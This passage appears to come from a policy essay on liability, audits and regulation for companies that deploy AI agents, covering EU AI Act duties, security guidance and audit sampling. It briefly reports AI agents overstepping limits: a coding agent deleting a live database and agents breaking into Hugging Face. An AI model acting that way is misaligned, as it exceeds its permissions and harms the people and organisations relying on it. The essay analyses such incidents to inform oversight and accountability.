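A shop's agent could do £100,000 of harm and a bank's £4.9 million, so the shop should spend £10,000 on precautions and the bank £70,000. The regulator can't tell the two companies apart and knows only that the average harm is £2.5 million, so the best single standard is £50,000. Victims collect compensation after only one accident in four. The last column adds both companies' spending to the harm society can still expect.

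| Arrangement | Shop spends | Bank spends | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal | £10,000 | £70,000 | £160,000 |
| Strict liability alone | £5,000 | £35,000 | £200,000 |
| One standard for both | £50,000 | £50,000 | £200,000 |
| Strict liability and a £10,000 minimum | £10,000 | £35,000 | £195,000 |

The single standard makes the shop spend five times as much as it should and lets the bank spend too little. Liability alone makes the bank spend more than the shop, as it should, but both companies spend too little. When a minimum standard is combined with liability, the minimum corrects the shop's spending, and the fear of claims still makes the bank spend more than the minimum.

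Combining liability with a standard brings a modest gain here. The gain would disappear if companies always paid in full, because liability alone would be enough, or if they hardly ever paid, because liability would add nothing to a good standard.

Shavell also considers the case where a regulator knows something that companies don't. With agents, each side probably has information the other lacks. A regulator that collected incident reports might notice that a model update had caused the same error at thirty companies, but it would not know that one of them had left an access token with broad permissions in an old file.

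Some rules would also make lawsuits easier to bring. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every agent to an identified person or organisation, checking its actions against legal terms as it works, and letting somebody revoke its authority. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it, which a register could record. Criminals would not register their agents, though organisations could refuse to deal with unregistered ones. Blycha, Myint and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing in practice.

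### What binds a deployer now

Much of what governments have published about agents is advice, and the EU has postponed its most detailed duties for deployers. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26 of the EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk AI | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
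| AI literacy duty in the EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI | Binding, but weaker since July 2026: they must support their staff's understanding of AI, no longer ensure it |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | Binding; proposed changes are not yet law |
| EU financial-sector rules | Banks, insurers and similar firms | Binding |
| Singapore's data protection act | Organisations that handle personal data | Binding; guidelines on generative AI are advisory, and in June were still a proposal |
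| IMDA's framework for agents | Organisations that deploy agents | Advice |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Developers, vendors and operators | Advice |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary |

The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Lawmakers wanted to give businesses more time because many technical standards and guidelines were unfinished. The rest of the Act mostly kept its timetable, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows general application beginning in August as planned.

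When Article 26 applies, a deployer of a high-risk system will have to follow the instructions of its provider, which is the Act's term for the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
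- monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights
- report serious incidents immediately.

Most of these duties resemble controls a careful company would use anyway. The duty to suspend is especially useful because it gives a worried employee a legal reason to stop a profitable system. The six-month minimum for keeping logs seems short, because a lawsuit may begin years after an accident.

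However, Article 26 will not cover many of the agents discussed here. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be high-risk even if it can only read their CVs. PocketOS's coding agent could delete a live database, but it probably would not count as high-risk because writing software for car rental firms isn't on the list. The list makes sense as a way to protect people from unfair decisions, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes new Commission guidelines on what counts as high-risk, which were still a draft in July.

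A bank's agent that explains overdraft fees is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses whether a customer can afford a loan is. The bank will also have to assess how the loan agent affects people's fundamental rights, as VDE, a German technology association, points out. The bank can meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplicate work, but it helps customers only if those rules deal properly with agents.

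### Older duties that already cover agents

The GDPR already requires a shop in the EU to protect the addresses its refund agent reads, with security that suits the risk. It also requires a written assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. EU institutions are negotiating changes to the regulation, and Freshfields, a law firm, expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

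Singapore's proposed guidelines on generative AI would make the deployer primarily responsible for complying with the data protection act. They advise deployers to find out about a supplier's safeguards before buying, according to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026). They also treat records of an agent's activity as data that the deployer must protect, so a company that logs everything for safety has more personal information to secure.

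The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks to manage the risks of their computer systems and suppliers, test those systems and report major incidents. These duties apply when a bank buys an agent from a vendor, whether or not the Act mentions agents.

An Australian case, *ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), shows how a general duty can work. The Federal Court found that a financial advice company had breached its duties as a licence holder by failing to manage a known cyber risk adequately. The financial regulator brought the case, so no customer had to show a loss or pay for a lawyer. Blycha and colleagues cite the case when discussing what directors should know about agents.

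### What the voluntary guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They say that until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. CISA (2026), an American co-author, announced the guidance on 1 May.

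Many companies already use agents for work that is hard to describe as non-sensitive, such as issuing refunds, which involves reading home addresses and sending money. The agencies can be strict because their guidance is not binding and they have no refunds to process.

The guidance is more useful on design. The people who build or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs of their own actions. The agencies also want companies to deal with agents within their existing cyber-security programmes, so a company can begin without setting up a separate department.

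NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and applies to almost any use of AI. That breadth has kept it usable as the technology has changed, but it doesn't specify details such as the refund limit a shop should set for its agent.

### Duties on the companies that train the models

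Other measures concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Examples are Illinois' SB 315 and the accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

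These measures affect the shop only indirectly. A better-tested model may ignore its instructions less often, and a developer that has to document its tests may be able to tell its customers more. But supervising the developer will not reveal that a shop gave its refund agent a payment tool with no limit. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, while most risk management remained voluntary.

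Voluntary promises can have legal consequences. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people with its public statements about safety. The state has yet to prove these claims. If it does, companies will have more reason to keep the safety commitments they announce, but may also have a reason to announce fewer.

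### How an audit works

An auditor compares what an organisation does with a written list of requirements. A certificate records that the organisation met them at a particular time or over a particular period. For the shop, the auditor would first agree on the scope, which might include the refund agent, its payment tool and the employees who supervise it. She would read the shop's policies and then test whether they describe what really happens. She might repeat some of the shop's tests, such as requesting a £101 refund, and trace a few refunds from the customer's email to the payment.

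Such tests are good at establishing facts about ordinary code, accounts and records. They are less reliable for checks that people perform thousands of times. Suppose employees approved 4,000 refunds and failed to check 5% of them properly. If the auditor examines 25 at random, the chance that she finds nothing wrong is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%

She would need to examine 59 refunds to reduce that chance below 5%, and be able to tell from the record whether somebody had checked each one.

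The agent's behaviour is even harder to check. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that records can be scattered across several agents and that current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions. It says such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". That seems too pessimistic for a £100 limit, but about right for a general assistant with a browser.

An agent may also change before its certificate expires. If the vendor replaces the model every three months and the auditor comes once a year, her test results apply to the model in use for only three months of the year. She can partly solve this by auditing how the shop handles changes. For example, she could pick two past model updates and ask for the test results the shop had before each went live. The shop could also run the £101 test automatically every day and send her the results.

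Buyers should check what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A vendor certified under it has shown that it has a system for finding and handling risks, but not that a particular agent will ask before deleting a database.

### How an audit becomes paperwork

Documents are easier to check than behaviour, so companies and auditors may end up checking only documents. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, written before the EU postponed that deadline, gives the example of a company that offers its organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and show what that person is allowed to decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system last behaved abnormally.

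Most medium-sized companies have a policy on keeping records, but many can't show that it covers a particular AI system's logs or that anyone knows how to retrieve them. An auditor can check both by, for example, choosing a refund the system handled four months ago and asking to see the log that afternoon.

Auditors also have an incentive to avoid findings the company dislikes, because the company usually chooses and pays them and can hire someone else next year. METR took no payment for its investigation of OpenAI, but OpenAI still limited what METR could examine. A regulator or insurer could appoint the auditor instead, or at least receive the full report. The regulator or insurer should also compare each auditor's reports with later incidents, because an auditor whose clients all pass and then keep having accidents is missing problems.

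### The case against rules in advance

Companies have to pay for compliance even if they would never have had an accident. A £50,000 audit costs 5% of revenue for a company with sales of £1 million, but 0.005% for one with sales of £1 billion. Strict rules could therefore leave agents mostly to large firms.

The EU's amendments give smaller companies simpler documentation, lighter quality-management duties and lower penalties, but White & Case notes that many of the substantive requirements remain. Company size is a questionable reason to relax a rule. A firm with two employees can run an agent with access to hundreds of clients' systems, and such a firm is the least able to pay if the agent destroys them. It would be better to base the requirements on what the agent can do. A company of any size whose agent has a £100 spending limit and no access to other people's systems would then have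 little to prove.

Rules can also go out of date. A rule written in 2023 about what chatbots may say would have done little to prevent a coding agent from deleting a database in 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The EU's delay shows a related problem, since companies that prepared early for August 2026 did so without the finished standards.

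An agent will need an identity, limited permissions, a log and an off switch whichever model it runs on. Because these requirements change slowly, lawmakers could write them into law and leave the details to standards that experts revise more often. But the experts who have time to write standards often work for the largest companies, so small deployers and likely victims would need a place in the process too.

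The fear of losing customers does less to restrain companies whose agents harm strangers, because strangers aren't choosing whose product to buy. Hugging Face, for example, was not choosing between OpenAI's agents and a competitor's when OpenAI's agents broke into it. This weakens the objection, which some critics will raise, that customers already punish unsafe companies. It also weakens a similar argument about lawsuits. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that, for many products, product liability may add little because the fear of lost sales and existing safety regulation already make firms careful.

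### How a standard comes to define reasonable care

Advice that nobody enforces can still affect a lawsuit, because a court needs a benchmark to decide what a reasonable company would have done. If several governments recommend setting limits in the payment tool, a shop that set its limit only in the agent's instructions will have to explain why.

Binding rules count for more because, in many American states, breaking a safety law is itself negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and protect the kind of person who was harmed. The claimant must still prove that the breach caused the harm.

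A claimant could also try to use the strictest guidance against almost anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend agents for low-risk, non-sensitive work. The shop's refund agent does more than that, so a lawyer could argue that using it at all was careless. However, the guidance has a disclaimer that it is general material, not legal advice. A court would probably look at which precautions the shop took instead of treating every departure from it as a fault.

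A company also cannot rely on its competitors being equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Working radios would have warned the crews, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, a shop that leaves old access tokens in place may be careless even if most other shops do the same.

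Blycha and colleagues argue that, given the incidents already published, a responsible director could no longer approve an agent that might act irreversibly unless its authority is limited and can be revoked. They extend this to agents that employees use without permission, because directors must take reasonable steps to find out what is happening in the company. That is demanding, but a company that has never asked its staff which agents they use would struggle to show that it had taken such steps.

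### Whether compliance should excuse a company

A company that has followed every rule will want protection from lawsuits if its agent still causes harm. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) offers an economic argument for some protection. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of an unpredictable judgment may stop firms from doing useful things. If society gains more from an activity than the firm does, it can be worth setting safety standards in advance and reducing the legal risk for firms that meet them. Compliance should rule out liability in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others.

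The earlier example of the shop and the bank shows the danger of a complete excuse. The £10,000 minimum worked because the bank could still face claims and so spent £35,000. If meeting the minimum protected it from every claim, the bank would spend only £10,000. Its chance of an accident would rise from about 3% to 10%, and the total yearly cost from £195,000 to £520,000. A £50,000 standard would avoid this, but the shop would then pay for precautions it doesn't need.

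Letting compliance excuse a company from all liability is therefore safe only if the standard is strict enough for the most dangerous companies it covers. Standards for agents are still far from strict enough, and a regulator that set one too low might not find out until after a serious accident. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care but let the claimant argue that the company should have done more. A legislature that wanted to reward compliance further could protect compliant companies from punitive damages but still make them compensate the people they harmed.
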